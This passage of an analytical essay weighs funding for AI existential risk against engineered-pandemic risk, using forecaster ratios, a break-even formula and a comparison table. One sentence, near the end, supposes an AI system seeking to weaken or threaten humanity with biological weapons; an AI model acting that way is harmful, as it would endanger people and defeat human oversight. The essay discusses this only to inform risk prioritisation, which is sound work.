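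80,000 Hours ranks AI as somewhat more pressing than catastrophic pandemics, but "probably not massively" so. It accepts much of the case for prioritizing pandemics, including that AI risk is more speculative and that biosecurity has clearer remedies. It still puts AI first because it considers an existential catastrophe from AI more likely and because AI safety has fewer people and less money relative to the problem.

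The argument from precedent is also much stronger for a funder who wants to prevent large death tolls than for one who cares mostly about extinction. The Black Death killed at least a tenth of humanity, which no AI system has done, but no known pathogen has come close to killing everyone. A funder focused on extinction therefore can't dismiss AI for lacking a precedent like the Black Death and then extrapolate from the Black Death to human extinction.

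Lewis and Snyder-Beattie measure neglect differently. In 2020 Lewis estimated that the world was spending the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on catastrophic biological risks, after discounting general health work for its limited relevance, and tens of millions on AI safety. By that estimate, biology then received at least ten times as much funding. Snyder-Beattie counts only people who work on the very worst cases, and there seem to be very few of them in biology.

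Official budgets don't settle the question. Lewis says the US government planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while 80,000 Hours gives $17 billion for American biodefence in the same year, presumably because the estimates cover different programmes. Lewis's figure for AI safety is also out of date because, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, the field has grown rapidly since 2023.

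### The break-even calculation

Suppose that the AI risk is A and the pandemic risk is B, and that a certain sum of money would remove either a share a of the AI risk or a share b of the pandemic risk. Spent on AI, the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by A × a. Spent on pandemics, it lowers the chance by B × b. The two do equal good when

b ÷ a = A ÷ B

If the AI risk is three times larger than the pandemic risk, a pandemic programme must remove three times as large a share of its risk to match an AI programme that costs the same. On Ord's figures, removing 1% of the AI risk would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the pandemic programme would have to remove 3% of the pandemic risk to achieve the same reduction. At the superforecasters' ratio, it would have to remove 38%.

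The next table also shows how much of the AI risk a plan would have to remove to match one that halves the pandemic risk.

| AI ÷ pathogens | Whose ratio | Pandemic share that matches 1% of the AI risk | AI share that matches half of the pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Oxford poll | 2.5% | 20% |
| 3 | Ord; XPT domain experts | 3% | 17% |
| 10 to 30 | Snyder-Beattie's illustration | 10% to 30% | 1.7% to 5% |
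| 38 | XPT superforecasters | 38% | 1.3% |
| 250 | Fodor | Impossible | 0.2% |

If AI risk is 38 times engineered-pandemic risk, AI work that removed more than about 2.6% of its risk would do more good than eliminating engineered pandemics entirely. With a ratio of 3, AI work would have to remove more than a third of its risk to do so. Biosecurity specialists can reasonably claim that a dollar achieves three or even ten times as much in their field as in AI work, but it could achieve 38 times as much only if AI work were almost useless.

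Hardly anyone has estimated a and b. Aird's database includes two guesses from 2019 by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that doing some portion of the safety work really well could raise that value by about 5%. He called these numbers "very made up". Taken at face value, they imply that excellent AI safety work could remove half of the damage, the same share that Snyder-Beattie's team claims for pandemics. If both are right and the costs are equal, the larger risk should come first. Neither Christiano's guesses nor the database includes the cost of halving the damage from AI.

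#### Which ratio to use

Averaging the probabilities from the XPT's two groups with equal weight gives 1.69% for AI and 0.505% for engineered pathogens, a ratio of about 3.3. This is much closer to the experts' ratio of 3 than to the superforecasters' 38, because the superforecasters' probabilities are so small that almost all of both averages comes from the experts. Giving the superforecasters 90% of the weight raises the ratio to only about 6, and it passes 20 only when their weight reaches about 99%.

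The superforecasters' ratio of 38 should guide a decision only if the decision-maker is nearly certain that the superforecasters are right. The same arithmetic applies to Fodor, whose probabilities are so small that they add almost nothing to any average with Ord's. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the experts deserve the weight it gives them, and the pathogen estimate in their ratio still comes from seven people.

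#### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares whole programmes, but a donor usually adds a little money to existing work, and extra money tends to achieve less as a field's funding grows. If we make the simple assumption that each doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk, the value of one more dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending. With Lewis's $1 billion for biology and, say, $50 million for AI safety, an extra dollar in 2020 would have been worth 20 times as much in AI safety as in biology if the two risks were equal, and 60 times as much with the risk ratio of 3. If only $50 million of the biological spending addressed the worst cases, it would have been worth only three times as much. Better data on what current spending covers could therefore matter as much as a better forecast.

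The calculation also leaves out every benefit except a lower chance of extinction or existential catastrophe. Masks and disease surveillance would save lives in ordinary pandemics, and safer AI systems would presumably cause fewer accidents and less misuse. A government that mainly values its present citizens should add these benefits before comparing the two risks. The pandemic benefits are easier to estimate because people have measured the harm from past outbreaks.

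Timing could affect which risk to spend on first. The superforecasters placed about 92% of their AI extinction risk after 2050, and the AI experts about 63%. The biorisk experts expected most of the risk of a very large engineered pandemic to come before 2050. If those forecasts are right, a funder could deal with pandemics first and still have time for AI, particularly since Snyder-Beattie thinks a crash programme could carry out his plan in about two and a half years. But the superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so their dates for AI risk may be too late.

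Removing one risk is also worth less if the other catastrophe happens anyway. If the AI risk is 30%, Snyder-Beattie's illustrative figure, and the two risks are independent, preventing an engineered pandemic from ending humanity would lose about 30% of its long-run value. Preventing an AI catastrophe would lose only 1% to 3% because of the pandemic risk. This adjustment favours preventing AI catastrophe, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratio between the two risks.

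In practice the two risks aren't independent, and some measures reduce both. Snyder-Beattie suggests that good defences would make biological weapons less attractive to an AI system that wanted to weaken or threaten humanity. The formula would include only the effect of such defences on the pandemic risk.

Finally, money is not interchangeable with people. 80,000 Hours advises readers to weigh their own skills and motivation as well as the size of the problem, and a virologist might achieve far more than three times as much in biosecurity as in AI safety. Careless work could also make b negative. 80,000 Hours warns that searching for unknown biological dangers could reveal information that helps an attacker.
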